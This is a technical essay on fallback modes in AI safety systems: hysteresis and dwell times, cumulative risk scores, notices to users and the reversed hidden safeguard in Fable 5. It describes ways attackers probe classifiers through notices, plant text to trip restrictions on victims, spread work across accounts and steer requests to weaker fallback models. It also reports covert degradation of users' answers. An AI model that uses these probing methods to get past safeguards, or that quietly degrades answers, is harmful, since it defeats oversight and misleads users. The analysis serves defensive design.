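With a running total, outsiders can also trigger the restrictive mode more slowly, by planting text that raises the scores of several requests until a victim's account exceeds the limit. The damage then depends partly on how quickly the total falls. Determined attackers can keep their own totals low by dividing the work among several accounts, so cumulative scoring is most useful where opening an account requires payment or proof of identity. Those are also the conditions under which a random threshold can deter attackers.

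## How long should a system stay in a mode once it has switched?

A system that leaves its restrictive mode too soon can flip back and forth, and it may miss risk that builds up over many messages. A system that stays in the mode too long can lose hours or days of service to a single false alarm, which gives attackers more reason to trigger it. Control engineers have rules for when robots and aircraft should return to normal operation. A language-model service can easily copy these rules, but most of the guarantees behind them don't carry over.

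### Rapid switching

Suppose six messages in a row have risk scores of 0.65, 0.72, 0.66, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.39, and the threshold is 0.7. The system enters its restrictive mode at the second message, leaves at the third, enters again at the fourth and leaves at the fifth. It switches four times, although the first five scores differ by at most 0.07.

Control engineers call rapid switching back and forth across a threshold "chattering", and in a machine it wears out moving parts. In a chat service, the user gets answers from two models in turn, and an attacker learns which wordings fall on each side of the threshold.

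Hysteresis prevents this by using a lower threshold for leaving the mode than for entering it. With an entry threshold of 0.7 and an exit threshold of 0.4, the mode after a message with score s is

- restrictive if s ≥ 0.7
- normal if s < 0.4
- unchanged if s lies in between.

A dwell time is the minimum time, or number of messages, that the system stays in the mode after switching. This pseudocode combines the two rules:

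```
mode = normal
for each message:
    s = score(message)
    if mode is normal and s >= enter:
        mode = restrictive
        stayed = 0
    else if mode is restrictive and s < leave and stayed >= dwell:
        mode = normal
    if mode is restrictive:
        stayed = stayed + 1
    answer the message in this mode
```

With `enter` and `leave` both at 0.7 and `dwell` at 0, this is the single threshold. Lowering `leave` to 0.4 adds hysteresis. Raising `dwell` to 3 instead adds a dwell time of three messages.

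| Score | Single threshold | Hysteresis | Dwell time of three messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 0.72 | Restrictive | Restrictive | Restrictive |
| 0.66 | Normal | Restrictive | Restrictive |
| 0.71 | Restrictive | Restrictive | Restrictive |
| 0.68 | Normal | Restrictive | Normal |
| 0.39 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Switches | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The steadier rules restrict three or four messages instead of two. They delay only the exit from the restricted mode, because entering it late would let the risky message through.

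### The Simplex architecture

Deciding when to switch back is a central problem in the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001 for machines whose best controller is too complex to verify. That controller normally runs the machine, while a simpler, verified one stands by to bring it back to safety. A decision module monitors the machine's state and hands control to the verified controller before the machine reaches a point from which that controller couldn't recover. Engineers have since used the pattern in flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026), which proposes applying it to teams of AI agents.

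Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built a version for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path. A controller trained on simulated runs of three existing controllers normally drives the robot, and a verified controller limited to 0.5 metres per second takes over when necessary. The robot returns to the trained controller only if

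(predicted next state is safe) and (time since the switch ≥ T_d),

where T_d is the dwell time. To find T_d, they simulated the verified controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. The slowest recovery from the states they judged safe took 12.45 seconds, so they used that figure for every switch.

The Simplex design kept the robot safe on a track with square corners. A deliberately undertrained controller strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path on its own and up to 0.94 metres inside the design. That was still more than the maximum of 0.68 metres predicted from simulations, whose random paths didn't include corners that sharp. The robot stayed within its limit partly because the limit allowed a margin beyond the predicted maximum.

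The dwell time of 12.45 seconds slowed the robot. With the fully trained controller, it averaged 0.492 metres per second on that track, barely more than the 0.490 it averaged with the verified controller alone. At that speed, the robot covers about 6 metres in 12.45 seconds, and the sides of the track were 7.5 and 10 metres long, so a switch at a corner kept it in its slow mode for most of the next side.

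### Measuring recovery instead of waiting

A fixed dwell time assumes the slowest recovery every time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measure the recovery instead. They use a Lyapunov function V, a single number that combines the robot's distance from the path with the error in its heading. Like the height of a ball rolling down into a bowl, V keeps falling while the verified controller is in charge. They prove this for every state where V is at most some value c, and return control when

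V ≤ α × c,

where α, the hysteresis ratio, is between 0 and 1. If c is 10 and α is 0.8, the trained controller takes over again once V has fallen to 8.

The system can check directly from V whether the robot has recovered, so it needs no dwell time. In 1,000 idealised simulations with one verified controller, recovery took 2.8 seconds on average and 4.45 at most. A fixed dwell time long enough for the slowest run would have kept the robot in its slow mode more than 50% longer than the average recovery took.

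Changing the ratio made no consistent difference. The researchers tried 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 (no hysteresis) and found similar deviations from the path. They attribute this to the robot entering its safe mode at the edge of a large region and leaving it inside a much smaller one, which already creates the gap that hysteresis is meant to provide.

The proof depended on an accurate model of the robot. In the idealised simulations, predicting the robot's state one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept it within 1 metre in all 4,000 runs. With the same setting and deliberately injected faults, the real robot strayed between 5 and 11 metres, depending on the set-up. Only predictions 15 steps ahead kept it within the limit in every test.

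A third rule requires the risk to have been acceptable for T seconds without interruption. Sprague and Ögren (2023), in *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*, implement it with a counter that rises while the risk is acceptable and drops to zero when it isn't. They show that adding this condition doesn't stop a robot from eventually finishing its task, provided the design already guaranteed that. (As printed, their formula also resets the counter once it is full, so a programmer should hold it at its maximum instead.)

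Unlike a dwell time, which runs from the switch, this counter restarts after each bad score. Suppose the system needs three consecutive messages with scores below 0.7 to leave its restrictive mode. In the example of six scores, the counter reaches one at 0.66, returns to zero at 0.71 and ends at two, so the system would still be in its restrictive mode.

In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, the robot returns to its advanced controller only from a state where nothing that controller does could make the robot unsafe within a set time. This also guarantees that the robot stays in the normal mode for a minimum time.

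### Which guarantees carry over to language models?

The same arithmetic applies here, so with a dwell time of D messages, the pseudocode can switch at most twice in every D + 1 messages, whatever the score measures. Hysteresis prevents random variation smaller than the gap between the two thresholds from flipping the mode back and forth. But an attacker can cause larger changes. The automated search against commercial classifiers lowered some scores far enough to cross both thresholds at once.

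The robot's verified controller drives it back to the path, and the dwell time is how long that takes. A fallback model offers no such guarantee of recovery, because it answers the next message but can't control what the user types after that. The risk may fall because the user changes the subject, or it may not fall at all. An operator therefore can't derive a dwell time from the fallback model's behaviour and has to choose one by weighing the drawbacks of shorter and longer times.

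The system also has no trusted measurement of risk, because the risk score comes from a classifier reading text that the attacker may have written. A robot's position sensors make errors too, but those errors are not deliberate. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses control theory to steer a model's internal state while it writes, but it relies on a learned classifier to define which states are safe, so a proof that the model stays in the "safe" region is only as reliable as that classifier.

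*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) tries to allow for such errors. An earlier method kept the text formally safe but let it come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold. The new method enforces a minimum distance from the threshold and steers the text back to a larger distance, much like hysteresis. The analysis still applies only where the score changes smoothly and the steering has some effect.

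Several papers that borrow the Simplex pattern acknowledge these limits. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of industrial advice from language models, has an independent evaluator judge the model's proposals, but states that it doesn't inherit Simplex's formal guarantees. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents fail by reasoning badly and ignoring protocols, which methods for hardware faults weren't designed to catch. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance.

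The most useful remaining idea is separation: the safety argument rests on the gate and the fallback, so developers can replace the main model freely. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that nobody had stated exactly when separation holds, and that a widely used way of certifying such gates violates the conditions for it.

Safety guarantees for single exchanges also weaken quickly over a conversation. If a model stays safe with a probability of at least p in each exchange, the guaranteed probability that it stays safe through all k exchanges is only p^k. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* that with p = 0.95, this probability falls to 60 percent after 10 exchanges, 36 percent after 20 and 8 percent after 50. At the same p, an operator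 who wants a 90 percent guarantee can allow only two exchanges.

They propose a better bound for conversations that tend to keep their distance from the unsafe region. Let β be the lowest probability that an exchange stays safe and also keeps a set share of that distance. The bound is then β^k. Any exchange that meets this stricter condition is also safe, so β can't exceed the true value of p, and β^k is higher than p^k only if p was underestimated. The formal guarantee also covers only small edits to a message (five characters in the main experiments) and excludes attackers who gradually change what they ask for.

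### Remembering a conversation

A system that judges each message separately misses harm spread across several. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) calls content classifiers "coarse approximations" of a safe region and says they can't keep a conversation inside one. Recent detectors therefore keep a running score. *THRD* (2026) rates each message from 1 to 5 and combines the ratings over time, while *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) raises an alert as soon as its score crosses a threshold.

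The way a system combines the scores also determines how long it remembers them. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, starts by showing why an average fails. If every message scores 0.5, so does any weighted average of them, and a conversation can continue like that forever under a threshold of 0.7. Corll's formula, for filters that match suspicious phrases, is

score = highest message score + 0.45 × (share of messages with a match) + 0.15 × (number of kinds of match − 1),

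with bonuses for steadily rising scores and near-repetitions, and a maximum of 1. Four messages that each score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase now get 0.95, and the filter blocks the conversation. In tests, it caught 534 of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.2 percent of about 10,000 harmless ones. It caught none of the attacks in two other collections, which used innocent language throughout.

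The formula implicitly determines when a system can switch back. In one of Corll's examples, four messages score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, with matches for two kinds of phrase, and the conversation's total is 0.875. If the user then sends only harmless messages and the old ones stay in the record, the share of messages with matches falls slowly, and the total first drops below 0.7 at the fifteenth harmless message. If any message scores 0.7 or above, the total never drops below 0.7, because the conversation's highest score never falls.

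Harmless messages can also lower an attack's score. Four messages that each score 0.3 for the same kind of phrase have a combined score of 0.75, but adding one harmless message lowers it to 0.66. Corll found that harmless opening messages contributed to 15 of the 54 missed attacks.

Alternatively, the system can give older scores less weight. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* recommends this for long sessions. If the system multiplies its running total by 0.9 before adding each new score, a message's contribution halves after about seven more messages. When every message scores the same, the total can't exceed ten times that score, so an attacker whose messages all score 0.19 never reaches a limit of 2.

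*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* also tests what such a system should add up. It tracks how far a conversation has drifted from its original purpose, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed and whether the model is refusing less often. A plain weighted sum of these signals ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one only 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A small trained network did so 99 percent of the time. But when the researchers excluded one type of attack from training, a related network averaged about 65 percent on that type.

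Detection also came late, as the better network flagged conversations with an average of 1.8 of their eight user messages left. Part of this delay is unavoidable, because measuring a trend takes several messages.

Corll cites evidence that a model that has given in to one jailbreak can remain compromised in later exchanges, even on other topics. This is another reason for a system to remember a conversation after the subject changes. If it returned to normal at the first harmless message, it would switch the conversation back to the strong model too early.

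### How an adversary uses the delay

Hysteresis can leave users stuck in the restrictive mode if their ordinary work scores fairly high. Suppose a security analyst's messages all score between 0.4 and 0.7. These messages never trigger the restrictive mode on their own. If an outsider plants a document that raises one score to 0.72, the analyst enters the mode and can't leave it by working normally, because no score falls below 0.4. With a single threshold, the same document would have restricted only one message.

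A maximum stay would limit this. When it ends, the system could reassess the user against the entry threshold of 0.7, which the analyst's work doesn't reach. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* recommends requiring sustained low risk before the system clears a conversation, and counting repeated scores near the threshold as a sign of risk. That makes sense against someone probing the threshold, but it would keep the analyst in the mode even longer.

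Attackers who want to leave the mode can behave well for a while. If the system switches back after a set number of harmless messages, a program can send twenty in a minute, whereas a person might need half an hour. If it switches back after a set number of hours, both have to wait equally long, although an attacker with several accounts can wait on all of them at once.

Lengthening the stay doesn't make the system better at distinguishing attackers from honest users. Suppose a system has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each attack attempt, and restricts the account for a fixed period after each flag. An attacker with one account is caught nine times on average before succeeding. At a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, an honest user who sends 1,000 requests a month is falsely flagged once every two months on average.

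| Length of restriction | Attacker's average wait before a success | Honest user's average loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 hours | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 9 days | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 63 days | 3.5 days |

A longer restriction multiplies both figures by the same factor. An attacker with ten accounts can make ten attempts before having to wait, and gets through in under four days on average even with the seven-day restriction, while the honest user still loses 3.5 days a month.

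### What one trip costs

Suppose an organisation of 500 people loses access for seven days, the period that OpenAI mentions for its cybersecurity models. The loss is

500 users × 7 days × 24 hours = 84,000 user-hours.

If the restriction covers only the user who caused it, the loss is 168 user-hours. If we count only a 40-hour working week, the wider restriction loses 20,000 user-hours and the single-user restriction loses 40, so the ratio is still 500 to 1.

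Shared restrictions also become more likely as an organisation grows. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of tripping the limit in a given week, an organisation of 500 has a 39 percent chance that somebody will. Doubling a small organisation roughly doubles both the chance of a trip and the number of people who lose access, so the expected loss of access roughly quadruples. An outsider also has more people to target, and only needs to get the most exposed one to trip the limit. Doing this once a week would keep everyone locked out.

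| What the system remembers | Risk it can catch | Cost of one false trip | How an attacker escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the current message | A single openly harmful request | One message | Rewords the request |
| The conversation | Harm built up over several messages | The rest of the conversation | Starts a new conversation |
| The account | Harm spread over conversations and days | All of one user's work for the period | Uses another account |
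| The organisation | Misuse divided among several of its accounts | Everyone's work for the period | Joins another organisation |

Each wider memory catches something that the narrower one misses. An operator could therefore use all of them, restricting a conversation based on evidence from that conversation but restricting the account only after repeated evidence.

To limit a restriction to one person, a system must know who sent the request. For users who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests using a session ID as the safety identifier. A restriction tied to a session ID does little harm if the system imposed it by mistake, but an attacker can escape it by starting a new session.

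A narrow restriction can also last a very long time. In its general safety checks, OpenAI may block an individual user's code after what it judges to be a high-confidence violation, and it says it can't currently unblock a code. That user's loss has no fixed end, so the figure of 168 hours would be far too low.

### Returning all at once or in steps

An abrupt return restores full capability as soon as the condition is met. This is simple, but an attacker who has waited gets everything at once. It also encourages operators to choose long restrictions, since they can only choose between a complete block and no restriction.

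Some control engineers make the change gradual by mixing the two controllers' commands, giving the verified controller more weight as the machine nears danger. Jäger and colleagues (2026) point out that such blends are hard to prove safe because the commands can cancel each other out. An AI service can't usefully average two models' answers, but it can make the change gradual by restoring permissions one at a time.

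Suppose the organisation of 500 is blocked for one day and then spends six days with an extra check on each answer. It loses 12,000 user-hours, instead of the 84,000 it would lose if blocked all week, and works more slowly for the other 72,000. The extra check still gives the operator some protection against a patient attacker during those six days.

The intermediate step also produces evidence, because a user who can still work under closer checks keeps sending requests that the system can score. The system can use those scores to shorten or extend the restriction. A fully blocked user sends nothing to score, so only the passage of time or a human review can justify ending the block. Attackers can send harmless requests while under closer checks, so good behaviour should count for less than a verified identity or a reviewer's decision.

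*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposes tightening restrictions in steps: a warning with a request to clarify, extra confirmations, a more conservative model and finally the end of the session. An operator could use the middle steps in reverse to lift the restrictions. But each step needs its own entry and exit thresholds, and a user whose risk estimate stays between the two can get stuck, as the security analyst did. A time limit on each step would prevent a single planted document from holding someone there indefinitely.

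## Should users be told when the mode changes?

A user who doesn't know that the mode has changed can't contest a false flag, wait out a restriction or take the work to another model. A notice solves that problem, but an attacker can also use it to learn which side of the threshold a request fell on. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to withhold this information by hiding one of its safeguards, and reversed the decision within two days.

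### What a notice is worth to an attacker

Suppose an attacker has 16 versions of a request, ranked from mildest to most alarming, and knows that the mildest one passes. The attacker tries one from the middle and rules out half of the versions based on whether a notice appears. By repeating this with the remaining versions, the attacker needs only four requests in total to find the most alarming one that still passes.

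If the service instead gives no notice and weakens its answers, so that 40 percent are wrong rather than the usual 20 percent, the attacker can learn little from a single answer. The attacker could send each version 30 times and conclude that the safeguard is on if at least 10 answers are wrong. That test gives a false alarm 6 percent of the time and misses an active safeguard 18 percent of the time. Finding the boundary then takes about 120 requests instead of four, with some chance of error at each step.

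In this example, silence raises the number of tests an adversary needs from one to 30, but it doesn't prevent probing. Honest users would also need 30 tests to find out whether the service is weakening their answers, and most would have no reason to run any.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post said that flagged requests on three subjects (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation) would fall back to a weaker model, and promised to tell users whenever this happened. The next day, the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) pointed out that a fourth safeguard appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures.

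This safeguard covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure that trains them. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and the card stated that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The passage lists the possible methods: changing the prompt, altering the model's internal signals as it runs, or retraining a small set of parameters.

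Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If each of those organisations sent a typical amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to about 30 percent of their requests, or more. If they sent ten times as much, it would have been about 3 percent, or more.

Protests began within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The next day Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement to Wired and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests in the apps would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and refusals on the API would include a reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has described the visible version since 11 June, but the restriction on frontier model development stayed in place.

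### Why Anthropic hid it

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic explained to developers why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower area. Anthropic could therefore launch quickly with very few false positives.

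Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this reasoning within limits. A visible downgrade gives everyone an "oracle" for what the classifier catches, so the company has to block a much wider area. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites an automated method from the UK's AI Security Institute that found ways past Anthropic's classifiers by using the flag on each attempt as feedback. Such a search works much less well if the only sign of failure is a subtle bug in the answer.

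Another question in the essay is why, if hiding works, Anthropic didn't hide the safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse seems more dangerous. In biology the company was equally short of time but chose a visible fallback with a very wide margin. Readers of the essay disagreed about whether hiding would have worked. One expected a well-funded foreign developer to learn to recognise weakened answers within hours. Another doubted it, because a developer who has never seen the model's full-strength answers has nothing to compare the weakened ones with.

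Hidden weakening was also hard to build without side effects. Anthropic reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and produced signs of apparent distress, but that the launched version did not increase those signs.

The company had separate reasons for restricting this work. It didn't want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, and its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models. The company also said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

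### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected to the restriction itself, and telling users about it doesn't resolve that objection. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hampering everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

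The secrecy drew wider protest. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the approach "shockingly hostile". Users also worried that they had paid for deliberately degraded work, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Researchers could lose more than money, since a failed experiment might mean either that the idea was wrong or that Fable's work had been degraded.

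A visible fallback can distort a measurement too, but the evaluator can correct for it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Anthropic reports 84.3 percent for Fable 5, compared with 88 percent for Mythos 5 (the same model without the added safeguards) and 82.7 percent for Opus 4.8. Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 percent of the trials. If the other trials matched Mythos's average, the ones that fell back averaged about 70 percent. An evaluator who didn't know about the fallbacks would attribute the 84.3 percent to a single model.

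Evaluators also have to check the model name in each response, because the handoff marker can be missing. When Anthropic's sticky routing sends a later API turn straight to the weaker model, Opus, the response includes the name of the model that wrote it but lacks the usual marker, because no model declined the turn. Software that checks only for the marker will attribute Opus's answers to Fable.

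Hidden errors are also hard to fix because users can't report false positives they never see. The company loses that evidence and some of its incentive to improve the classifier, and it could widen the safeguard's scope without anyone outside noticing. After the reversal, one reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the maths in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice.

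Mowshowitz thinks the worst damage comes from doubt, which also affects people whose requests never trigger the safeguard. He would accept ten times as many visible switches to get rid of the hidden ones. Suppose 5 percent of answers about machine learning are poor for ordinary reasons, and every answer the safeguard weakens is poor too. If the safeguard affects 0.03 percent of a user's requests, it causes about 0.6 percent of their poor answers, but if it affects 30 percent, it causes about 90 percent. Users who don't know which group they are in can't tell whether the safeguard is the likely cause of a poor answer.

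The critics were right about the secrecy, even though Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives with the visible safeguard while it refined the classifiers. An undisclosed false positive can spoil a result that an honest user goes on to trust, whereas a user who is notified usually gets an answer from a somewhat weaker model.

### Telling only those who ask

ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations in 2025 was only a little more open. The Decoder reported that users could learn of a switch only by asking ChatGPT which model was answering. One user's technical review found that harmless emotional messages and questions about the chatbot's own persona also triggered the switch. Critics called the practice patronising and wanted to know when and why ChatGPT switched models.

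Telling users about a mode change only if they ask helps just the people who already suspect something. Someone probing the system can ask after every message, so this policy mostly keeps the information from other users.

OpenAI later promised not to switch models without telling users. That promise covers GPT-5.6's additional safety check, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT now announces switches in emotional conversations.

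### Charging for refusals

An operator can keep notifying users when the mode changes and charge for each probe. Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output if the category is biology, frontier model development or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. As of September 2026, it had measured few false positives in these categories. Cybersecurity refusals that come before any output are free, which spares the many legitimate users whom that classifier flags but also lets adversaries probe it for free. If a refusal interrupts an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written, whatever the category.

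The price depends on the length of the input, which puts honest users with large projects at a disadvantage. An attacker who sends 1,000 probes of 500 tokens each pays for 500,000 tokens. A researcher with a 250,000-token project pays for the same amount after two false flags, ignoring any discount for repeated text. In the apps, Anthropic also charges separately for the Opus answer that follows, but credits the cost of having the second model process the conversation again.

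If users are charged for refusals, an outsider could also cost a victim money by planting text about dangerous biology in the victim's documents to trigger refusals.

### Limits on accounts

Refused requests count against a customer's rate limit whether or not Anthropic charges for them. This slows an attacker with one account. But in a busy application whose users share one limit, one person's probing can use up capacity that the others need.

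Restricting an account after repeated flags makes probing riskier, but the Gemini detector's error rates suggest that many of the restricted accounts would belong to specialists. Mowshowitz considers bans on individual accounts almost useless against foreign adversaries, whom Anthropic named as the main target of its restriction on frontier model development.

Looking for patterns across requests also requires keeping records. According to The Decoder, Anthropic stored Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days at launch, and for up to two years if it flagged a violation. Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of this retention policy. The policy burdens organisations with confidential work, even if they never trigger a flag. Customers can use another Anthropic model, Opus 5, without having their data retained.

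### Vague notices and late notices

Operators can also limit what a notice reveals. Anthropic's API refusals usually include a category but not the score, so an attacker can't see how close a request came to passing. An operator could go further and use the same wording for every refusal, whether it came from a classifier or the model itself.

Vague wording would probably hide little from adversaries. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) distinguished a guardrail's blocks from a model's own refusals by behaviour alone. Their average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false identifications, was 98 percent on new prompts. They could also work out which categories of content a guardrail was designed to block. Vague wording therefore mainly burdens honest users, who cannot tell which part of a request to change.

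Delaying the notice would slow an attacker more. If the service reported its switches once a day, the four-step search among 16 versions would take four days instead of a few minutes. The attacker could still finish in one day by sending all 16 versions on the first day, though this takes more requests. To prevent that, the operator would also need to limit requests or accounts.

Delayed notice hurts some honest users more than others, depending on their work. An evaluator can wait until the next day and then exclude the affected answers. A company investigating a break-in needs to know at once that a weaker model has replaced its usual one, and so does a programmer whose next ten steps build on the answer.

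### When a flag reveals a flaw in the code

A flag can reveal information about the material being reviewed as well as the threshold. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described what it calls Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery. According to its *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, guardrails meant to keep models from helping attackers can point to problems that defenders can interpret and act on. If a safeguard fires while a model reviews code, the code may contain a vulnerability.

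Suppose 100 of 10,000 files contain a serious flaw, and review requests trigger the safeguard for 60 percent of the flawed files and 5 percent of the sound ones. The safeguard then flags 60 flawed files and 495 sound ones. About one flagged file in nine has a flaw, compared with one in 100 overall, so a team with limited time would do better to check the flagged files first.

An attacker who can read the same code gets the same hint that it may contain a flaw, even if the model never describes the flaw. Hiding the safeguard would make the hint harder for both the attacker and the team to see. If the safeguard is visible, a team that treats each flag as a nuisance gives up its chance to find the flaw before the attacker does.

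## How can a system be built so that steering the mode gains little?

An operator can make the switch harder to steer, or narrow the gap between the modes so that steering matters less. Narrowing the gap often helps more. Suppose the main model fails on 0.5 percent of harmful requests, meaning that it gives help it should have refused, and the fallback model fails on 5 percent. If attackers steer 80 percent of harmful requests to the fallback, the system fails on

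0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.1%.

Halving the steering to 40 percent lowers this to 2.3 percent. Improving the fallback so that it fails on 1 percent, with the steering unchanged, lowers it to 0.9 percent.

With m for the main model's failure rate, f for the fallback's and s for the share steered, the overall rate is

m + s × (f − m).

The attacker's gain is s × (f − m). To reduce it to 0.9 percent without changing the fallback, the operator would have to cut the steering rate s from 80 percent to about 9 percent. That would be hard for any detector to achieve when the attacker knows how it works.

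### The minimum-protection rule

If attackers can steer every request, s is 1 and the system is only as safe as its fallback. An operator should therefore set a maximum failure rate and require every mode that a request can reach to meet it without help from the switch. If no mode fails on more than 1 percent of harmful requests, steering can't push the system above 1 percent. (The words that steer a request might also weaken a model's refusal, so the operator has to measure each mode with those words included.)

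Requests can also reach modes that nobody chose. A backup model may take over when servers fail, or a weaker one when a budget runs out. Some systems let a request through when a safety check returns no verdict, for example because a malware scanner's model refuses to read a file.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, calculated how forced switching would affect AI agents, using recorded runs in which the agents encountered planted instructions. They took 13 configurations that sent each task to either a cheap model or a safer one, and assumed that an attacker could force every task to the cheap model. Twelve configurations still recorded no harm. In the thirteenth, the share of tasks that ended in harm rose from 0.27 to 5.94 percent. The twelve all used the same cheap model, so the result is effectively a comparison of two cheap models, but it fits the formula because the damage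 depended on which model the attacker could send the task to.

The rule should compare harm as well as refusals. A fallback that fails ten times as often but gives a tenth as much help each time does the same expected harm, so a less capable fallback can be acceptable even if it refuses less reliably.

The same reasoning applies to a bypass that keeps a request on the strong model. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, so the bypass gained its user very little. Anthropic still trained a classifier to block it.

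An attacker who stays out of the restrictive mode faces the main model without the protection of the switch, so that model needs its own safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes training GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials.

### What the rule costs

The most obvious drawback of a cautious fallback is that it refuses more harmless requests. Among 44 models that Bhatti and Vaddina examined, the one with the lowest rate of harm refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. If an operator simply picks the most cautious fallback, every user switched to it will face those extra refusals.

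Extra checks also use compute. In the earlier example, a query uses 20 units on the strong model and 1 on the weak one. If a safety check adds 0.5 units to each query on the weak model, average compute per query rises by about 2 percent when half of the queries go to each model, and by about 24 percent when 95 percent go to the weak model. The rule therefore increases compute most for the operators who save the most by switching.

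Some small models may never meet the limit. The operator then has to retire them or take away the tools and data that would make a failure serious.

Switching between models for safety may not be worthwhile. Bhatti and Vaddina studied routers that send each request to whichever model seems least likely to respond harmfully. When the test requests came from familiar categories, these routers beat the best single model. When whole categories were new, the tuned routers sent every new request to a single model for 82 to 91 percent of the combinations of models, and it was the model the operator would have picked from the training data anyway. An operator who finds this can remove the router, which leaves attackers nothing to steer. Removing it doesn't help an operator who switches to save money or to withhold a dangerous skill.

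### Downgrade attacks on encrypted connections

Internet engineers have dealt with a similar problem. TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, has several versions, and the old ones have known weaknesses. A browser and a server normally agree on the newest version they both support, and the protocol protects that negotiation against tampering. But some old servers handled unfamiliar versions badly, causing connections to fail, so many browsers retried with older and older versions.

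*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) showed how an attacker could exploit the workaround. Someone who controls the network makes every attempt with a newer version fail, even though both sides support it, until the browser offers SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS. The attacker can then use a flaw in SSL 3.0's encryption to recover secrets, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in, without having to break the newer version. This takes an average of 256 requests per byte, or about 5,000 for a 20-byte cookie.

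The first remedy was a signal. Moeller and Langley (2015), in *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks*, standardised it as follows:

1. A browser that retries with an older version adds a marker meaning that this is a fallback.
2. The server compares the version on offer with the newest one it supports.
3. If the server supports something newer, it refuses the connection with a specific error.
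4. The browser can then try again with its newest version.

A server that doesn't recognize the marker ignores it, so the browser can still reach old servers. The marker protects a connection only if both sides have updated their software. A refusal doesn't prove an attack, because a network glitch can also cause a needless retry.

TLS 1.3 builds more of the protection into the negotiation. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* requires each side to finish by sending a code computed from the whole exchange, which exposes any message changed on the way. A server that supports version 1.3 but settles for an older one must also write a fixed marker, whose first seven bytes spell "DOWNGRD", into the random number it sends. A browser that supports 1.3 must break off the connection if the marker is present. The server's signature usually covers that number, so an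 attacker can't remove the marker undetected. The specification's goal is for both sides to end up with the settings they would have chosen without an attack, which is close to control-plane integrity.

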